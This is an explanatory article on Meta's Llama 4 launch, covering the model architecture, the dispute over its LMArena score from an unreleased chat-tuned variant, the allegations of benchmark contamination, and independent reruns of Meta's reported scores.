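# The Llama 4 launch of April 2025 and how it led to Meta's superintelligence push

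## What did Meta release in April 2025, and what had it promised?

Llama 4 is the fourth and most recent generation of Llama, Meta's family of large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth. Within days people were disputing the scores Meta had advertised, and in June Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rebuilt the company's AI effort as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

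### Llama before 2025

FAIR, Meta's research lab, introduced the first Llama models in the 2023 paper *LLaMA*. They had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. FAIR trained fairly small models on a great deal of text, which made them cheap to use. Its 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

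Researchers had to apply for access, and Meta offered no commercial licence. Within weeks the full model leaked online. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that so many developers then asked for an open release that Meta's leaders held weekly calls about it. Some executives worried about their legal position if someone used the model for hacking, and about how to charge later for something people were used to getting free. Zuckerberg decided in favour of an open release, and on 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 online for research and commercial use. Earlier that year he had set up the GenAI group under Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive, to build models and get them into Meta's products fast. The group later built Llama 4.

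Meta calls Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative objects because Meta does not release its training data and its licence has restrictions that ordinary open-source software does not. Llama 2's licence, for example, restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which in practice meant Meta's big competitors. "Open-weight" is more exact, because others can download the trained parameters and run them.

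Meta could give away models that cost billions to make because it did not depend on selling access to them. Advertising brought in $46.8 billion of its $48.4 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025). Zuckerberg argued on that call that if enough of the industry standardised on Llama, chip makers and software platforms would tune their products to it and Meta's costs would fall. Meta already relied on Apple's and Google's app stores to reach phone users, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system again. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, however, told Goldman that giving the models away was "hard to justify" on economic grounds alone.

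Meta released Llama 3 in stages in April and July 2024, ending with a model of 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, reported that this model performed on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4 across a variety of tasks. Its results against newer rivals were more mixed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model scored 51.1, compared with 53.6 for GPT-4o and 59.4 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, no earlier open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones, and many developers adopted it. By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, estimated that over 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama.

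### A goal "to lead", and at least two delays

On 29 January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 3 had been meant to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". He said the models would be natively multimodal, meaning that they would handle images as well as text from the start of training, and would have "agentic capabilities", meaning that they could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were "looking good too", he said. He expected several releases on different dates, as with Llama 3, and thought Llama and open source could well become the most advanced AI models in the world in 2025.

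Meta also faced new pressure from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just won wide attention with a cheap and capable open model. On the same call, Zuckerberg said Meta was still digesting what DeepSeek had done and hoped to adopt some of it. He added that if the world was going to settle on one open standard, it should be an American one. Meta planned capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for the year, most of it for the core business.

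On 4 April, the day before the launch, Kalley Huang reported in The Information, a technology news site, that Meta had delayed Llama 4 at least twice. One reason was that during development the model had fallen short of the company's hopes on technical benchmarks, especially in reasoning and mathematics. Meta also worried that it was worse than OpenAI's models at humanlike spoken conversation. The report relied on two unnamed people, but they spoke before the launch, so the bad reception could not have influenced their account.

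*Meta nears release of new AI model Llama 4 this month* (Priyanka.G, 2025), a Reuters summary of the same report, adds that Llama 4 would borrow from DeepSeek and that at least one version would be a "mixture of experts". Meta had considered that design for Llama 3 but rejected it because it thought a conventional model would train more stably.

Huang's sources expected the release later in April and thought it might slip again. Meta released Scout and Maverick the next day, a Saturday.

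### The three models

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement, introduced all three models. Meta also published a model card, the fact sheet that usually comes with a model, and NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page reproduces it. Together they give these specifications:

| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
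| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Context window (tokens) | 10 million | 1 million | not stated |
| Training text and images (tokens) | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion | not stated |
| Status on 5 April 2025 | released | released | still in training |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In a conventional ("dense") model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Maverick alternates dense layers with expert layers. In each expert layer, every token goes through one shared expert and one of 128 others. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters, and Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

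Maverick is cheap to run because it uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, a model does two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. The largest Llama 3 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters, so it needs about 810 billion operations per token. Maverick is almost the same size but needs about 34 billion, roughly a twenty-fourth as many. On its *Llama 4* product page, Meta estimates that serving Maverick costs $0.19 per million tokens when the work is spread over many machines, and $0.30 to $0.49 on a single server.

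Maverick still needs enough memory for all 400 billion parameters, because the next token may go to any of the 128 experts. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the model takes 800 gigabytes. The H100, the Nvidia chip on which Meta trained the models, holds 80 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them holds 640, too little for Maverick. Meta therefore also released a version that stores each parameter in one byte, which takes about 400 gigabytes and fits on one server.

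The same sum explains Meta's claim that Scout runs on a single chip. Scout needs about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, nearly three chips' worth, but only about 55 at four bits. The benchmark scores Meta reported, as given in NVIDIA's copy of the model card, all come from the 16-bit models, not from the four-bit Scout that fits on one chip. That chip was also a data-centre part, well beyond what most hobbyists had at home.

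The computing needed for training also depends on active parameters. Scout took 5 million hours of chip time and Maverick took 2.38 million, although Maverick is almost four times the size. Both models do about the same work per token, but Scout was trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

Meta used Behemoth as a "teacher" model for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the teacher's outputs as well as from the text itself. Ordinary training shows the student only which token came next, while the teacher adds much more information by supplying probabilities for all the tokens that might have come next. Meta trained Maverick on both signals, with a formula that shifted the weight between them as training went on. It generated most of the teacher's outputs during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data, which spread out the computation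 needed to run a model of two trillion parameters. The announcement's opening summary says Scout was also distilled from Behemoth, but its technical part describes the process only for Maverick.

Meta again released the models under its own licence. OSAI Index, which grades AI models on openness, notes that downloaders had to accept the licence and provide a lot of personal information. It found code for running the models but none for training them, and no technical paper. Meta had published a long technical paper for Llama 3, but for Llama 4 outsiders had only a blog post and a model card to explain how it had built and tested the models.

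### What Meta claimed

Scout's headline feature was a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of 10 million tokens. This was about 80 times what Llama 3 could handle, and Meta suggested using it to summarise many documents together or to reason over a whole codebase. But Meta had trained Scout on stretches of only 256,000 tokens and relied on changes to the architecture to make it work on texts about 40 times longer. As evidence, Meta presented tests in which the model retrieved a fact hidden in a very long text, and measurements of how well it predicted code over 10 million tokens.

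Neither is much like the uses Meta had in mind. The model card includes a closer test, in which the model translates between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a book about the language. Scout scored slightly lower with the whole book than with half of it, getting 39.7 rather than 42.2 when translating into Kalamang and 36.3 rather than 36.6 when translating into English. Maverick, whose context window is a tenth the size of Scout's, did better on every version of the test.

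Meta also called Scout "more powerful than all previous generation Llama models". The model card only partly supports this. The instruction-tuned version of Scout beats that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 57.2 to 49.0 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. It also scores slightly higher on general knowledge and coding, but slightly lower on multilingual mathematics. Without instruction tuning, Scout trails the older model on all five text benchmarks. These results are respectable for a model with a quarter of the parameters. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in Meta's tests Scout also beat small models from other companies (Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and Mistral 3.1) on most of seven benchmarks.

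Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash "across a broad range of widely reported benchmarks" and matched DeepSeek's new V3 model on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. Maverick's results on the model card are clearly better than those of any model in the Llama 3 family. It scored 69.8 on GPQA Diamond and 43.4 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test on which the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 27.7. The card includes only Llama models, so readers had to go to the announcement for comparisons with rivals.

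Meta compared only Behemoth with its competitors' stronger models, saying that it outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. This claim came closest to January's promise to lead, but nobody outside Meta could run the model. Meta also described Behemoth as state of the art among "non-reasoning models", a category that excluded the systems then setting records in mathematics. The release included neither the reasoning models that Zuckerberg had mentioned to investors nor speech. Scout and Maverick take in text and images and produce text and code.

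In one of the announcement's main points, Meta wrote that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena is a website that ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. It converts the votes into an Elo-style rating, a system borrowed from chess. Al-Dahle gave the same figure in a launch statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced. Meta did not offer the experimental chat version for download.

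## How did a Maverick that nobody could download rank second on LMArena?

Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, but the score belonged to a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and never released.

### From votes to a score

LMArena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type in any question, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer or declare a tie. The site then shows which models wrote them. Because visitors bring their own questions, a developer cannot simply train a model to memorise the answers.

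Counting wins alone would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, to find the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most likely. If model A has the rating R_A and model B has R_B, the share of votes that A should win against B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A's expected share of the votes depends only on the gap between the ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives A about 64% of the votes. A 400-point lead gives 91%. But a 20-point lead gives only 53%, so a model can rank several places above another even when voters barely prefer it.

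### Second place, and the fine print

The experimental Maverick immediately ranked second on LMArena, according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, The Verge Today's copy of a story from The Verge. Researchers then found fine print in Meta's documentation saying that the version on LMArena was "optimized for conversationality". The news site TechCrunch was the first to report this.

Meanwhile, people were trying the public version of Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that several testers found large differences between the model's performance on LMArena and its performance elsewhere, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

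LMSYS (2024), the research group that started LMArena, published the site's rules on unreleased models in March of that year. A developer could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, wait for its rating to settle and receive the result privately. A model counted as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public service offered it. The experimental Maverick met both conditions, yet it appeared on the public leaderboard under Meta's name.

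Two days after the launch, LMArena criticised Meta in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes, with the questions and both answers, so people could judge for themselves. It also promised to tighten its policy and to add the version of Maverick that the public could download.

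By 12 April the released Maverick ranked 32nd, according to an update from The Decoder. AINews reported that the older models above it included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Meta had said Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks. But a low rank on LMArena is weak evidence of poor ability. The Decoder pointed out that Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used for demanding work.

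Meta said in its defence that it tests all kinds of custom versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name. But the listing carried no notice that the result did not apply to the model people could download. Meta's launch post did mention the experimental version, but used it as evidence of Maverick's performance for its cost, even though nobody could buy or run that version.

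### What the voters saw

The published votes show that the model had a recognisable style of long, heavily formatted answers full of emojis. A commenter on AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that nearly every answer opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" and that simple questions often got a thousand words or more.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how the two Mavericks' answers differed. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model pairs of answers and asked which one showed more of a trait. Their "strength" measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the trait doesn't distinguish the models. The experimental Maverick scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.96 for using more bold and italics, 0.95 for being more enthusiastic and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question more. A strength of 0.97 means that Gemini picked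 the experimental version as the more verbose one in at least 97% of pairs.

LMArena voters tend to reward several of these traits. When Findeis and colleagues compared the same kind of annotations with people's votes, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Conciseness was negatively correlated with votes, at −0.09. None of these correlations is large, but they suggest an advantage for a model that writes long, well-laid-out answers.

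Voters have sensible reasons to prefer such answers, since a longer answer often covers more and headings make it easier to follow. But they can see bold text and a friendly opening at a glance, while checking the facts takes work. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 127,000 votes on a French government leaderboard. It found that bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, or about 18 points on the Arena scale, for each standard deviation of difference between the two answers, after controlling for length, vocabulary and which models were competing. The link was much weaker in conversations with several turns, perhaps because those users had read more, though the data cannot confirm this.

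LMArena already knew about the problem. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The ratings then estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

Fifth is still high, so length and formatting probably do not explain all of those votes, and tone may also have helped. When LMArena added emojis and sentiment to the controls in a later analysis, the experimental Maverick dropped again in the rankings, as did xAI's Grok-3. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which is the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. But that comparison does not control for other differences between the answers, and cheerful models may also be better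 ones.

Adjusting the ranking for style does not isolate ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found that their full set of adjustments moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking agreed no better with outside benchmarks than the original did. They recommend publishing the two rankings side by side.

### Twenty-seven private variants

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a much wider criticism of LMArena. It examined 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. They had become suspicious when an open-weight model they submitted seemed to appear in fewer contests than its closed rivals.

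To find private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March alone, just before Llama 4 came out. Google had 10 over the three months. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found no private models from academic labs and concluded that LMArena had told only some developers that they could test several variants at once.

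LMArena did not require developers to publish every result, so a developer could benefit from testing many variants by keeping the one with the best score and withdrawing the others. Singh and colleagues tested this with Cohere's own models. They first entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

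The intervals around the first pair of scores were about 20 points either way, so luck could easily produce the 17-point gap between them. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck alone and probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

Private variants also bring in data. With three variants on the site instead of one, Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test how useful such data might be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data. With none, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with a small Llama 3.1 model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from LMArena. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%. The gain did not extend to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

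The experiment makes it plausible that a developer with a lot of Arena data could teach a model what voters like without making it more capable in general. But as LMArena pointed out, an AI model judged those ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show how much the same training would raise a score based on human votes. It also does not establish that Meta trained on data from the site.

### How much was luck?

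Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even when all of them are equally good, because some score too high by chance. Suppose Meta had tested 27 equally good variants and each score had a measurement error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is realistic, since it corresponds to an interval of about 20 points either way, like those in Cohere's tests. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores would on average be about 2.0 standard deviations, or 20 points, too high.

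LMArena thinks the effect is smaller. It simulated testing 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each and found that the best one gained about 11 points. The highest of 50 draws is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the result implies a standard error of roughly 5 points in each model's score. With 27 variants, the gain would be about 10 points.

Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer favors better models as well as luckier ones. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of s and the measurement error is e, the top score will be 2.0 × √(s² + e²) above the mean on average, and luck will account for e²/(s² + e²) of that lead. When s and e are both 10, the lead is about 28 points, half of it due to luck. When s is 30 and e is still 10, the lead is about 63 points, with only about 6 due to luck.

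*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results for its own simulation. Its summary of the simulation puts the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50. Both cannot be right, because testing more variants should raise the best score. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, LMArena's researchers object that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues chose to put in, and that it mixes real differences between models with measurement error. They argue that a benchmark is meant to find the best model.

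The point about luck is fair, but it only helps users if the developer releases the model that won. Meta released a different version from the one it advertised.

The fall from second to 32nd is also much too large to be luck alone, so most of it must come from real differences in how much voters liked the two models' answers. In Cohere's tests, neighbouring models were three to four points apart, so a 20-point error would move a model five or six places. At the same spacing, thirty places would be a little over 100 points, so luck would explain roughly a fifth of the gap at most. This is only a rough estimate, because spacing varies along the leaderboard. Luck's share may well be smaller, because nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows whether all 27 variants were competing for the same place.

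Mark Zuckerberg more or less confirmed this later in April. In the podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Dwarkesh Patel said to him that Maverick was 35th on the leaderboard. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", while the version Meta released "has no tuning for that at all". He called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model, was not near the top either.

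He also told Patel that optimising too much for such tests had "led us astray", because it had not produced the versions of Meta's assistant that people used most or liked best. Meta now wanted to go by what its own users valued. That may be a good way to build a product, but it is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision three weeks earlier to put an Arena score in its main launch announcement. Outsiders also cannot check a measure that exists only inside Meta's apps.

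### LMArena's reply and its rules in 2026

LMArena denied favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that big labs entered more because they built more. According to LMArena, it had helped Cohere test nine models before release since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

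LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* was public, but it described how to test "an unreleased model" and did not state explicitly that a developer could test dozens at the same time. A later version added a sentence saying that all developers may test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues seem to have been largely right on this point, because a small lab could easily have read the rules without realizing that the practice was allowed.

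Some of the other disagreements were about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and put the share at 40.9%. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight models such as Llama (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The current rules, in Arena's (formerly LMArena's) *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026 and directly address what Meta did. Only publicly available models can appear on the leaderboard. A developer may show a score shortly before release if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

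LMArena also changed how it handles private testing. It used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from before release. If a developer had chosen a variant partly because it got lucky in testing, that luck carried over into the published score. Now a model that was tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label until enough people have voted on it after release. Developers can't use those later votes to choose which variant to release, so the votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on the score.

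Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish the score of every private variant and to cap the number a developer could test at once, suggesting a limit of three. The 2026 rules include neither measure. They also don't limit tuning a model to appeal to voters, and a developer that releases the tuned version keeps its score.

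## Were the other benchmark results manipulated?

Besides the Arena score, Meta published Maverick's results on ten benchmarks with fixed questions and known answers. The LMArena dispute made people doubt those results too, and an anonymous post accused Meta of training on the tests. Outside testers have since rerun five of the ten with the released Maverick and got nearly the same scores. This makes it unlikely that Meta reported scores the released model can't reach on those five, but it doesn't rule out training on the tests, which would raise the scores in the reruns too.

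### Three separate charges

Test-set contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data, so the model can recall an answer without working it out. The best proof would be the training data itself. Without it, testers can reword the questions and see whether the score falls. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and six models' scores fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points on law. *Hubble* (2025) planted test questions in its models' training data and found that what the models learned from a planted question did not carry over to a nearly identical one.

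Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on whatever they can collect from the web, and as Heise points out, that often includes benchmark questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites Meta's own Llama 2 paper as finding significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. Accidental contamination inflates scores just as deliberate contamination does, but it isn't cheating.

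Variant selection means testing several versions of a model and reporting the best result, or a different version's result for each test. Anyone can check for this by running the same tests on the released model, which should score lower than advertised if the reported results came from other versions. This check would miss contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers would still score well when someone else ran the tests.

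A developer can also tune a model to give the kind of answer a test rewards without showing it the questions. Comparing the tuned version with an untuned one would reveal this. Zuckerberg's admission leaves little doubt that Meta did this for LMArena.

### The anonymous post

The contamination accusation began with a Chinese-language post on 1point3acres, a forum popular with Chinese people in North America. The post appeared the day after the launch, and a translation soon spread on Reddit. The original poster claimed to be a researcher in Meta's GenAI group.

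Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* includes a long translation of the allegations. Their author writes that the internal model remained far behind the best open models even after repeated training, and that company leaders then "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process" to make the results look acceptable. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The author also claims to have resigned, to have asked Meta to leave their name off the Llama 4 technical report, and to have heard that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason.

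The translations differ on what would happen if the team missed an end-of-April deadline. In Neowin's version, Meta might stop investing, while the one in FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* mentions only "dire consequences". In both, the leaders suggest mixing in the test sets, but the author never says anyone did. Some news coverage missed this distinction, including Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, which says the post alleged that the leadership had mixed them in.

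The detail about the vice president was the easiest to check, and the evidence counts against it. Readers took it to mean Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research. She had announced her departure on 1 April, four days before the launch, and planned to stay until 30 May. VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that she worked in FAIR rather than the GenAI group. It also noted that she warmly thanked all her managers when she announced she was leaving, and that she promoted Llama 4 on the weekend of its release.

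The post's claims about weak results and an end-of-April deadline fit The Information's report from the day before the launch, but anyone could have read that report before writing the post. Llama 4 also has no technical report, so there is no list of authors to check. VentureBeat called the post "unverified" and found that many readers doubted it was genuine.

### The denials

Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of the GenAI group, replied on X within two days of the launch. He wrote that the claim that Meta had trained on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the complaints about quality to how the models were being hosted. Meta had released them as soon as they were ready, he said, so the hosting companies would need several days to get their implementations working properly.

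Licheng Yu, a research manager at Meta, also denied the charge under his own name, according to *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies*, DataFunTalk's summary of a Chinese news report. Yu had led the text-and-image part of Llama 4's reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying out answers and getting rewards for good ones. This was part of post-training, so he had direct knowledge of at least some of the work in question.

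Both men had an interest in denying the accusation, but they spoke under their own names, while the accuser was anonymous. Al-Dahle's denial was also narrow. He did not say whether Meta had used different versions of the model for different tests, and an executive could honestly deny training on test sets without knowing whether the 22 trillion tokens of training data included copies of a benchmark.

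### Rerunning the tests in Meta's table

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines seven tests into its Intelligence Index. Maverick first scored 49 on the index and Scout scored 36. The Decoder reported that Maverick then rose to 50 and Scout to 43, largely because the company began accepting multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A". Maverick still trailed DeepSeek's latest V3 model, which had scored 53 in the first round.

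Scores on individual tests are more useful for checking Meta's claims. Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E Instruct FP8* page gives results for a compressed, 8-bit version of the released model. Design for Online's *Meta* page reproduces Artificial Analysis's results, and the research group Epoch AI ran its own check of GPQA Diamond.

| Benchmark (% correct) | Meta | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI |
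|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 80.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 69.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 67 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 43.4 | 43.1 | 39.7 | |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 73.4 | 72.6 | | |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 92.3 | 92.5 | | |

The largest gap is on LiveCodeBench, where testers may have used questions from different periods. On GPQA Diamond, Meta's score is 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's, which is one standard error of Epoch AI's result. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 32% of the time. All three outside results are two to three points below Meta's, so there may be a small real difference, perhaps because the testers word their prompts differently. Epoch AI found no significant difference for any of the eight developers it checked.

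If Meta had used a specially tuned version for each of these five tests, the released Maverick should have scored clearly lower than advertised. It didn't, so choosing a different version for each test can have added very little to these scores.

The dates of the questions are better evidence about contamination. Meta says it collected Maverick's pre-training data up to August 2024. Maverick's LiveCodeBench score comes from problems dated between October 2024 and February 2025, too late for that data to include them. Maverick still did far better on them than the largest Llama 3 model, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But post-training came later, and the anonymous author claimed that leaders wanted to add the test sets during that stage.

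By contrast, Maverick's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, are some evidence of contamination. According to Artificial Analysis, it got 39% on an older set of problems, presumably from 2024, and 19.3% on those from 2025. Contamination would produce such a drop, since the older problems and their solutions were online before the data cutoff. But each year's contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is between about 12 right answers and 6, and the 2025 problems may simply be harder. Meta also had little reason to cheat on the AIME, since it was not among the ten benchmarks it reported.

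### New tests, worse results

Maverick did much worse on some tests that Meta had not reported. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, gives models long stories and asks questions that can't be answered by finding a single sentence. Models have to track changes over time, predict what comes next, and separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. With 120,000 tokens of text, Maverick got 28.1% right and Scout 15.6%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. Gemini had the advantage of reasoning at length before answering, but Maverick also did no better than Llama 3.3, an older and smaller Meta model.

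Andriy Burkov, an AI writer, had called Scout's 10-million-token window "virtual" because Scout was trained on much shorter texts. That cannot explain Scout's result here, since the stories were less than half as long as its longest training texts.

In the Aider Polyglot test, a model must solve 225 programming exercises by editing files in a prescribed format. If its code fails, the model sees the errors and tries once more. The main score is the share of exercises that pass after the second attempt, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page. Maverick scored 16%, about the same as Qwen 2.5 Coder, an older model less than a tenth its size.

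Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025), posted two days after the launch, described a "significant gap" between results on public and private tests. Maverick came fifth of 27 models on two public tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro, but 28th of 34 on a private test of tax questions and 37th of 54 on one about contract law. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so this gap is a reason to suspect that Meta trained Maverick on the public ones.

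The gap between public and private benchmarks is less clear than it sounds, though. Vals AI counted MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, as private, but the dataset is public. Maverick came last on it, and training on the test would have raised its score. On CorpFin, one of Vals AI's own finance tests, Maverick later ranked about average, at 20th of 39.

Al-Dahle's explanation doesn't fit this pattern well, because faulty hosting would have had to ruin the Aider score while leaving LiveCodeBench, another coding test, almost untouched. Faulty hosting could still have hurt the models, especially on long texts, which need a lot of memory.

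Contamination would explain high scores on familiar questions and low scores on new ones, but so would a model being good at short exam questions and poor at editing files or following a long story. Aider and Fiction.live use new questions, but they also test different skills from GPQA, so either could cause a low score. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, an OpenAI model released nine days after Maverick scored 66% on GPQA Diamond, against Maverick's 67%, and both scored 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. But the OpenAI model scored 32% on Aider, twice Maverick's score. Maverick's ARC-AGI-1 result was therefore not unusual for a model with its GPQA score, while its Aider result was poor, though the comparison does not show whether the cause was contamination or weaker editing skills.

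A better test would keep the skill the same and change only the questions. For example, someone could reword GPQA Diamond and see whether Maverick's score drops more than its rivals' scores do. Searching the training data for test questions would be better still, but nobody outside Meta can do that, and the company has described the data only in broad terms. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists public data, licensed data, and material from Meta's own services, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

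### LeCun's "fudged a little bit"

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist and was leaving to start his own company. He said Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

He is the most senior insider to have said publicly that Meta manipulated the results, but he did not run the project and, by his own account, had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He may have heard what happened from colleagues, and he did not say which models the team used for which tests.

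LeCun was also leaving on bad terms. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts his complaints that his new boss, Alexandr Wang, was inexperienced and that product teams had passed over his researchers' ideas for safer ones. He also considers large language models a dead end. His frustration with the product teams might have given him a reason to blame the people who built Llama 4, but his quarrel with Wang gave him no particular reason to, because Wang arrived after the model came out.

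LeCun described variant selection. In the quoted remarks he did not accuse anyone of training on test questions, so they don't support the anonymous post. They are also hard to reconcile with the reruns if he meant the five benchmarks that outsiders checked. He may have mainly meant the experimental Maverick on LMArena, which was public knowledge by then, or other tests, or Behemoth, which outsiders could not run.

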